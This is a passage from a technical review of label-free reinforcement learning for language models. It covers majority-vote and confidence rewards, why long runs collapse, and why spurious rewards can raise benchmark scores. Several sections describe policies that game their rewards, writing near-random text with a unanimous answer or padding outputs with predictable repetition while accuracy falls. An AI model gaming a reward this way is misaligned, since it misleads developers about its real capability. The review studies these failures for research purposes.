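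TTRL also takes a new vote each time it returns to a problem, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels stayed fixed. Wilson and colleagues tested this difference by relabelling rollouts from step 20 with the original model's majority answers. These older labels were right on 33% of problems, almost as often as the current votes (35%). But measured along the direction of the gold update, the update they produced was only 63% as long as the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

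Zhu and Kang's errors may also have been more coherent. Models trained on their wrong labels wrote answers 5.2–23.9% shorter than those of the model trained on clean labels. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens to 932 when every label was wrong. This similar change across many problems suggests that the errors shared a direction, much as in the experiment with flips by length, but only measuring the gradients could confirm it.

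Gupta and Joshi class these labels as errors that a policy can't learn to trigger, which tend to lower accuracy gradually. Human errors in training data can also do harm, even to large models. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 training examples in which people had translated questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. Because so many labels were wrong, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their coherence.

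## Why long training on many problems collapses

Wilson and colleagues found that voting errors mostly cancel in runs that ended after about 20 steps. When training on votes continues for hundreds of steps on thousands of problems, accuracy rises and then falls, while the reward keeps rising.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave an early report of this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. Average accuracy on AIME and AMC at first rose about as fast as it did when they trained with true answers. It peaked after 400–600 steps, at about twice its starting value, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed policy wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

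This earns a perfect majority-vote reward, because every vote is unanimous. The damage must have spread from problem to problem through the model's shared weights. If each problem were sharpened separately, it would settle on its own most common answer, and many of those answers are right. Repeated practice on the same wrong answers can't be the cause either, because accuracy peaked roughly halfway through the first pass, before any problem had repeated. One pass takes about 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step.

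He et al. looked for settings that prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same data with five different intrinsic rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, number of rollouts, KL penalty strength and number of problems per weight update. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning can delay collapse but not prevent it.

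That strong conclusion rests mainly on one small model, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on votes, and describes a more stable variant that also uses rephrased questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems. Voting helped for a while, but the policy collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. In their experiments, only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under voting.

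### Each reward has its own way of failing

The final state depends on what the reward measures. He and colleagues tuned each of their five rewards separately and found three patterns:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less.
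- **Repetition.** Token-level entropy and average log-probability are averages over tokens, so the policy can raise them by adding tokens that are easy to predict.

Repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a 500-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the policy then repeats itself for another 500 tokens with an average of −0.01, the average for the whole output rises to about −0.26, even though the solution is no better.

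A vote depends only on the final answer, so it gives no such incentive and does nothing to keep the rest of the text sensible. This may be why the policy trained by Shafayat and colleagues could write near-random text and still be rewarded.

Jin and colleagues found both very short and very long outputs when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They used four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Outputs averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, they averaged 731 to 1,049 tokens, depending on the confidence reward, compared with about 5,300 under rewards from real test cases. Words associated with reasoning also became less than half as common under the confidence rewards, while their frequency barely changed with real tests.

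In longer runs with 16 rollouts per problem, training with any of the rewards except self-certainty led to very long outputs instead, about 8,000 tokens against a limit of 8,192. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the outputs stayed short. A developer who watches only for shrinking answers could therefore miss this failure.

The loss of accuracy was smaller than in the worst maths runs. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from its peak of 16.6% to 13.9%, and with self-certainty it fell from 15.2% to 9.3%. A KL penalty reduced the damage for some rewards but didn't prevent it. Outputs also shortened in two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and, less uniformly, Qwen3-4B.

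Some of this damage was hard to undo. Jin and colleagues took policies from different points of the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more steps on real tests. The policy from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on real tests from the start, while the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. A policy trained for 105 steps on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8%. Even the policies that recovered did not clearly outperform training on real tests throughout.

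### The number of problems matters

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with majority-vote rewards. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the smaller the subset, the more often the policy saw each problem:

| Problems in the subset | Passes through the subset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
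| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward rises while accuracy falls |

The runs on the three smallest training sets were repeated with three random seeds. None of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs on 512 did. A policy that practised each problem 600 times did not collapse, but one that saw most problems only once or twice did.

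Test-time training benefits from this effect because its problem sets are usually small. In another comparison, He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on all of DAPO-17k, with 40 problems per step both times. Reward and accuracy rose and levelled off on the small set, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved, but accuracy rose and then fell when the model trained on the large set.

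Shafayat and colleagues had already suggested why long training on many problems collapses. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, so it has nothing more to learn. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the policy toward agreement.

He et al. attribute the stability to memorization, and measured how far the policy had moved from the original model. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference fits their explanation, but the collapse could also have caused it.

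Training on a small set can still collapse, as Wang and colleagues saw on AIME 2025. Confidence rewards also failed when Jin and colleagues trained on a fairly small set, the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test. Performance declined more slowly than on the full training set, but outputs shortened abruptly at around step 70, and accuracy with self-certainty as the reward fell from 16% to 10%.

### How undecided problems amplify a common push

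Ding proposed a theory in October 2026 that explains why more problems can make collapse more likely. It starts from Ding's formula for the average effect of a three-rollout vote on a single problem, with the two possible answers now written + and −:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of answering +. In a neural network, problems also affect one another, so Ding gives N problems one parameter in common:

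z_i = u_i + λv

Here z_i is the logit of problem i, meaning the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of answering +. The parameter u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the coupling, or how strongly v affects each problem. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number or answer format. Training then changes each logit at an average rate of

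dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩

where t counts steps, η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all the problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It gets slower as N grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term is the push from the shared parameter, which receives updates from every problem, so its strength doesn't depend on N.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and the other half lean equally strongly towards −. The two halves cancel in ⟨F⟩, and each problem sharpens towards its own answer. Now suppose that chance variation in the votes raises every logit by 0.1:

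| Logits before the push | F for problems leaning to + | F for problems leaning to − | Average after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.058, rising to 0.067 | −0.058, weakening to −0.047 | +0.010 |
| +2.0 and −2.0 | 0.080, falling to 0.076 | −0.080, strengthening to −0.084 | −0.004 |

In the first row, the problems are undecided, with the policy giving its preferred answer only 62% of the time. The push leaves a positive average, which moves the shared parameter further towards + and makes the push grow. In the second row, the problems are decided, with the policy giving its preferred answer 88% of the time, and the average moves the parameter back against the push. The switch from amplifying a common push to suppressing it comes at a logit of ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 79%.

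Collapse depends on a race between the two terms. As the problems sharpen, they move out of the undecided range and the push stops growing. With twice as many problems, this takes twice as many steps, while the push grows as fast as before. If a is the size of the initial logits, the total growth of the push is e^Λ, where

Λ = λ² · N · ln(F* / F(a))

and F* is the largest value F can take, about 0.096. Collapse requires enough growth to turn the small initial push, δ, into one that changes the minority's answers. This gives a critical number of problems:

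N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F* / F(a)))

The size of δ depends on the noise in training, so Ding measured the threshold in simulations instead. Collapse became likely once Λ reached about 2.6, or roughly a thirteenfold growth of the push. For an initial logit of 0.5 and a coupling of 0.1, F(a) is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514, so

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.1² × 0.514) ≈ 506

Directly fitting the simulated runs for this case gave 536. In the runs that collapsed, the reward went to almost 1 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level when there are two possible answers.

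The estimate of 506 can't be compared directly with the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems, because it depends on a coupling of 0.1 and a logit of 0.5 that were chosen, not measured from a language model. Doubling the coupling would cut the estimate to about 126. The simulations also ran for a fixed number of passes, whereas He and colleagues fixed the number of steps.

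The theory's qualitative predictions are more informative. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number rose from 189 problems for very undecided models to 8,740 for models just inside the undecided range. When all the initial logits were above 1.32, no answer changed in any of 288 simulated runs, even with much longer training. This pattern agrees with Shafayat and colleagues' observation that collapse came sooner on DAPO-17k than on an easier set of 12,000 problems, assuming that a policy is less decided on harder problems.

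Shared parameters can also protect a policy from collapse. If becoming more certain of its answer to one problem also makes the policy more certain of its different answers to other problems, all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. In the simulations, fairly weak coupling of this kind prevented collapse for every number of problems tested, up to 32,768.

### Testing the theory on a small network

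Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The networks first learned from some correct answers, reaching 82–92% accuracy, and then trained on their own votes. Ding did 924 runs in total.

One design removed the shared direction by running the network on the digits in both orders and subtracting one result from the other, which cancelled anything that pushed all answers the same way. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter back with a strong enough coupling, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in these networks.

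An ordinary Transformer, which already has such a direction, also became less stable as the number of problems increased. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Making the network less certain at the start also increased the number of collapses.

Predicting which runs would collapse was much less successful. Ding measured each network's couplings and logits before training and put them into the simulation. The simulation's predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of the combinations of network, settings and problem-set size, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. The simulation ranked runs by risk well but underestimated the overall risk, giving an average collapse probability of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed.

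In one condition, almost every problem started outside the undecided range, so the theory predicted essentially no growth of a common push. Yet 17 of the 42 runs in that condition collapsed. Changes in the couplings during training explain some of the theory's errors, but the couplings changed little in this network. Ding suggests that other shared directions, or an uneven split of initial answers in the smallest problem sets, may have contributed.

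Other shared directions mattered in another test. Ding added a reward for balancing the two answers across problems, which stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer. Accuracy still fell to about chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that split the problems evenly. A developer who checks only whether a policy repeats one answer would miss this collapse. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

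### Why short runs can look safe

Wilson and colleagues found that voting errors on different problems have almost no direction in common, which seems to conflict with a collapse driven by a shared direction. Timing may explain the difference. In Ding's model, the common push starts as sampling noise and grows exponentially, so it would be hard to detect early in training. Errors would share a direction only later, once the push had made the same wrong answer win the vote on many problems.

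The short runs do show early signs of trouble. Wilson and colleagues measured the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy during training. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the policy trained on votes, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when it trained on true answers. The share of outputs from which a program could extract an answer also fell, from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. After step 15, the entropy of the policy trained on votes rose sharply, which the researchers didn't analyse.

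The evidence that voting errors accumulated faster than a random walk also got stronger with each added step, as the p-value fell from 0.064 after five steps to 0.005 after nine. This is consistent with a small shared direction in the errors, but it doesn't show that the direction grows or causes collapse. Testing that would require measuring error coherence throughout a collapse, which neither study did.

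Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a policy returns to the same problems, and recommend a supply of fresh, varied ones. Fresh problems avoid repeating the same wrong label, but they don't seem to be enough to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' policy began to decline before finishing its first pass through the data, and He and colleagues' stable runs were the ones with the most repetition. In Ding's theory, a steady supply of new, undecided problems gives a common push time to grow.

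### Using collapse to compare models

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes. When He et al. trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DAPO-17k, its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. A model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a version fine-tuned on example answers collapsed later.

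Rahman and colleagues found that such preparation can determine whether training on votes works. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve when trained on votes. When they instead took the base version of the model and trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, training on votes produced substantial gains. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions, without the reasoning, did not have this effect.

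Developers often have to choose which of several models to train by reinforcement learning with known answers, and trying each one takes a lot of compute. He et al. suggest training each candidate on votes until it collapses. The *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, so that almost every rollout is rewarded for a wrong answer. A later collapse should indicate that a model's initial confidence is a better guide to correctness, and that the model will therefore gain more from training with known answers.

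Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a measure that needs no training.

Updating the weights after every problem made the test faster because it brings collapse forward. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. With 32 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and about 7,000 tokens per rollout, the test used about 1.19 billion tokens. Training all seven models for one pass with true answers would have used 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

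The saving depends on how soon the models collapse. One pass through the data takes about 530 steps at this batch size, so the test would take longer than ordinary training for any model that lasted beyond that. The strong correlation also comes from only seven models, three that collapsed by step 22 and four that lasted past step 110. It may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups, so it is little evidence of how well the test can rank two good candidates.

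He and colleagues describe the test as requiring no true answers, which holds for the training, but measuring reward accuracy requires an answer key for at least a sample of the problems. Without one, a developer would have to infer the collapse from other signs, such as a sudden jump in agreement or the same answer appearing on unrelated problems.

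## When higher scores do not show that the reward was right

A benchmark score measures the trained policy rather than the reward used to train it. Training can raise the score by making the policy finish its solutions, put answers where the grading program reads them, or rely more on a method it could already use. A reward unrelated to correctness can produce all of these changes.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how far such a reward can go. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

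| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 points |

When a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong outputs are equally likely to be rewarded. Youden's J is then zero, and the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts only random drift. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy rose by 15–20 points each time.

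Other model families rarely benefited. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse under the coin toss and the wrong labels, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with true answers.

### An existing habit

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and made up the output because it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with each reward unrelated to correctness raised the share of answers with code above 90%. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from prose to code.

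A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they rewarded boxed answers only in responses that contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. With this restriction, the wrong-label reward still raised the score on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

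### Three explanations for the coin toss

With random rewards, GRPO's advantages average to zero, so something else must push the policy in a consistent direction. Researchers have proposed clipping, memorized test problems and the model's strength as explanations.

Clipping in GRPO favours tokens the policy already tends to write, even when rewards are random. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. If a token's probability has risen by more than, say, 20% since sampling, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but allows those that would lower it. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the reverse. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so these two limits normally pull it back towards its starting value. But a token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. Only the lower limit can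 apply, so on average the token becomes more likely.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by removing it in three ways. Without it, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, though results varied widely with the random seed and some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect greater capability.

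**Contamination.** A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
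| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorized. They agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping drives the process, and disagree mainly about what gets amplified.

To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. They conclude that mathematical strength can't explain the gains on MATH-500. But the untrained model was much weaker at long calculations, so even if strength did explain those gains, we wouldn't expect random rewards to help with long calculations.

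The two AIME exams can be compared more closely because they have the same format. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the coin-toss reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding true answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This difference is consistent with contamination, in which the model had already seen the 2024 problems in training, although ten points on one exam is only three problems.

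Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they take as evidence against explanations based only on contaminated Qwen-Math models. The Llama results are more informative here because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team.

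Gupta and Joshi summarize this position as model strength. One way strength could matter is that random rewards disturb a strong policy less. If n of 16 rollouts are correct and the rewards are random, the total advantage of the correct rollouts is typically about √(n(16 − n)/15) in size, and equally likely to be positive or negative. That size is 2.1 when 8 rollouts are correct and 1.4 when 14 are. This explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong policy, but not why they help.

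Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

### Evidence from 2026

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the contamination account with the hypothesis that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. An experiment from October 2026, described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is harder to explain that way. It used coin-toss rewards to train an OLMo 2 checkpoint on prompts where random tokens replaced the question. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, the result was sharply different.

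These prompts contained no real problems, so the model could not have been rehearsing memorized answers to them. The instruction alone seems to have elicited a useful way of working, which training then reinforced. The test problems could still have been familiar. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to one model family. Two checkpoints also responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards, which may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in their OLMo models.

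The mechanism is still disputed. But under any of these explanations, a reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about correctness, so a 20-point gain on MATH-500 can't by itself show that a reward is informative about correctness.

### Low starting scores

Some reported gains are large because the starting score was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template.

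Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Scores also depend on the grading program. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the method of extracting answers can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

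### Losses inside an average

A model can get worse on individual problems even when there is a real gain in its average accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 77.2% to 81.0% after training on votes. Yet they classify 69 of the 500 problems (13.8%) as degraded and only 3 (0.6%) as learned. Their combined figures for three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 are 21.6% degraded and 0.7% learned.

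The definitions exaggerate this imbalance. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points. It counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%, so a problem that improves from 20% to 90% counts as "marginal stable". The losses also depend heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B degraded on only 0.8% of problems, compared with more than half for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

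As with Llama, the classification of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's problems is hard to reconcile with its reported score. Weighting each category's average change by its number of problems gives an overall fall of about nine points, but pass@1 rose by 3.8. One possible reason is that the classification's initial accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, so it may already include early gains that the model later lost.

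Breaking results down by type of problem can also show that a gain is narrower than it looks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audio experiment in which a single phoneme template accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

### What a convincing experiment needs

Each of these problems needs a control, and Gupta and Joshi recommend most of them in a reporting protocol. The most informative control repeats the training with a coin-toss reward and with a reward for format alone, keeping the model, data and number of steps the same. In Shao and colleagues' results, training on majority labels produced 93% of the gain from training on true answers (27.1 points against 29.1). After subtracting the coin-toss gain from both, the figure is 74% (5.7 points against 7.7). This subtraction is only a rough guide because the effects may not simply add together.

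Testing several model families shows whether the gain depends on behavior particular to one model. Using problems written after the model's training data was collected rules out memorized answers, and asking the model to complete truncated problems can reveal that older problems were in that data. The untrained model should get a good prompt and be graded by the same program as the trained one.

Researchers should also report results for each problem, pass@k as well as pass@1, and scores for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. A policy's pass@1 can rise even when it has lost some of its correct solutions, and its performance can collapse after the best checkpoint.

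These controls rule out other explanations for a gain, but they don't measure how accurate the reward is. To measure that, researchers need to compare the rewards with gold labels and report false positives and false negatives separately.

### Two label-free results

TTRL passes some of these tests. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a 27-point gain, while Shao and colleagues gained 10.2 points on the same exam with rewards assigned by coin toss. But TTRL trained on the exam questions and the coin-toss run did not, so that run isn't a proper control. In experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, which mostly trained on the test questions, coin-toss rewards produced nearly half of TTRL's average gain.

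Memorization of test problems can't explain all of TTRL's success. Lin and colleagues used TTRL to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 6.4% to 15.6% on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model, though the gain is only about three problems.

The evidence from model families other than Qwen is mixed. Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models for about 100 steps and found consistent gains only in the Qwen family, with few exceptions. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes and raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 8.2 points on MATH-500 and 10.7 on AMC. The longer training may explain the difference.

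Wilson and colleagues cite another TTRL result, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, as evidence that training on one problem helps with others. The model's familiarity with MATH-500 weakens that argument. Their comparison of updates from votes with updates from true answers is stronger evidence that votes carry useful information, because it doesn't depend on a benchmark score.

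The evidence for Intuitor, the self-certainty method of Zhao and colleagues, is weaker. Its gain of 6.8 points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B is smaller than the gain from coin-toss rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues, coin-toss rewards produced about half of Intuitor's average gain. Gupta and Joshi note that Intuitor's reward held up for 150 steps in the original study, but that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

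Intuitor's most striking result was that the model improved at programming after training only on mathematics. Memorized maths answers can't explain this, and neither can a more accurate reward, because rewarding correct answers produced no such gain. Rewarding self-certainty must have changed something else about the policy's outputs. Training the same model with random rewards and with a format reward would show whether that change depends on measuring confidence.

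## Improving the vote without checking the answer

A plain majority vote counts only the final answers to one wording of a question and weights them equally. Rollouts also contain reasoning and token probabilities, and researchers can collect more answers by rewording the question. They have used this extra information to choose better pseudo-labels, or to decide when a vote is too weak to train on. None of these methods checks whether an answer is correct, so they work only if wrong answers differ from correct ones in some way that shows in the model's outputs.

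### Agreement across rewordings

A correct answer should depend on what a question means, while a mistake may depend on how someone phrased it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, use this idea by having the policy answer each question as written, then rewrite the question and answer its own version. If an answer's share of the rollouts is p₀ on the original wording and p₁ on the new one, its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

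score = 2·p₀·p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The answer with the highest score becomes the pseudo-label. Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the rollouts on the original wording and 10% on the new one, while the correct answer gets 35% on both. Pooling the votes would give a tie. The harmonic mean is 0.17 for the wrong answer and 0.35 for the correct one, so the correct answer becomes the pseudo-label.

Wang, Huang and colleagues derive this rule from an information-theoretic objective that rewards well-supported answers and penalizes dependence on wording. Their proof has a gap because it replaces one term of a difference with a quantity that rises along with it, which can change the top-ranked answer. For example, the objective ranks an answer with shares of 15% and 5% above one with 8% on both wordings, but the harmonic mean ranks them the other way round. The rule is better seen as a sensible heuristic,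 and in their tests it did slightly better than the exact objective.

The experiments comparing Self-Harmony with plain voting used six benchmarks and five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on one benchmark at a time, with the same number of rollouts for every method. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Harmony beat plain voting by an average of 3.6 points. The gain was 6.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.1 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

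The Self-Harmony paper also reports a gain on problems where more than half of the votes had gone to a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.7% on these problems after training with Self-Harmony and 76.8% after training with plain voting. However, new votes by the untrained model were right about 76% of the time, so few of these problems can have had a stable false majority.

Rewriting can introduce errors. When Wang, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet the original and rewritten versions of a sample of grade-school problems, each model's two answers matched only about 89% of the time. Accuracy fell from 98–99% on the originals to 87–88% on the rewrites. If a rewrite changes the problem, the original's correct answer gets less support on the rewritten version, which sharply lowers its harmonic mean.

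Co-rewarding-I, the first version of *Co-rewarding*, swaps the labels between a question and its rewrite instead of combining them. The answer that wins the vote on the original question becomes the pseudo-label for the rewrite, and vice versa. If a wrong answer wins on the original and the correct answer wins on the rewrite, training rewards the correct answer to the original and that wrong answer to the rewrite.

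Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on 7,500 competition problems, scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with Co-rewarding, 79.8% with plain voting, and 80.2% with plain voting on both sets of questions without the swap. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the questions. When Wang, Huang and colleagues used a rewriter the same size as the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with Co-rewarding than with plain voting, by 7 points on AMC and 15 on GPQA.

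### Labels from a slower copy of the model

Co-rewarding-II keeps the original wording and takes the votes from a second copy of the policy, called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the policy's:

θ_teacher ← α·θ_teacher + (1 − α)·θ_policy

Here α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher follows the policy more and more slowly. If the policy suddenly starts giving the same answer to everything, the teacher's votes don't immediately reward that answer.

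The teacher still has to improve for its labels to improve. With DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 80.6% on MATH-500 with an updated teacher, 78.0% with a frozen one and 78.6% with plain voting. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 49.8%, 45.0% and 42.8%. A third version, which combines the teacher with rewritten questions, had similar results to the second.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

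*What If Consensus Lies?* describes SCRL, a method that accepts the most common answer as a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL also penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average token entropy. Even when scattered votes make the correct answer hard to find, a rare answer written with high uncertainty is probably wrong. On AMC, nearly all the penalized answers were wrong.

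If p(a) is an answer's share of the votes, H(a) is the average entropy of its rollouts and H̄ is the average for the whole problem, the reward is

r = L(a) − 0.1·(H(a) − H̄)

L(a) is p(a) for the pseudo-label, p(a) − 0.125 for a penalized answer and 0 for any other answer.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, four ended in 18, three in 24 (the correct answer) and one in 30. The lead of 18 is exactly 12.5 points, which is not enough, so there is no pseudo-label. The share of 30 is exactly 12.5%, so it escapes the penalty. Only the entropy term remains. Suppose the average entropies are 0.28 for 18, 0.21 for 24 and 0.29 for 30:

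| Answer | Reward | Advantage after GRPO's normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.0025 | −0.71 |
| 24 | +0.0045 | +1.29 |
| 30 | −0.0035 | −1.00 |

GRPO's normalization magnifies these tiny differences, so according to the published formulas, a problem without a pseudo-label still changes the policy, with confidence as the signal. This helps here because the correct answer, 24, has the lowest entropy. If 18 and 24 swapped entropies, the policy would learn to answer 18.

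SCRL's clearest gains came on hard problems with few rollouts. With 32 rollouts per question, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for plain voting, a difference of three problems. With 64 rollouts, the scores were 22.8% and 19.0%. The average gain over five benchmarks was almost 8 points in both settings, but most of it came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which plain voting failed. Without Minerva, the average gain was 2.8 points with 32 rollouts and 1.9 points with 64.

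For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the average gains were 1.6 and 0.7 points. Removing the penalties for unlikely answers lowered its AIME 2025 score from 8.4% to 1.2%, while removing the thresholds for pseudo-labels lowered it to 3.9%. On Minerva, this model scored 2 to 4 points lower with SCRL than with plain voting. *What If Consensus Lies?* attributes this to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers being written in several forms, which split the vote and made SCRL abstain too often.

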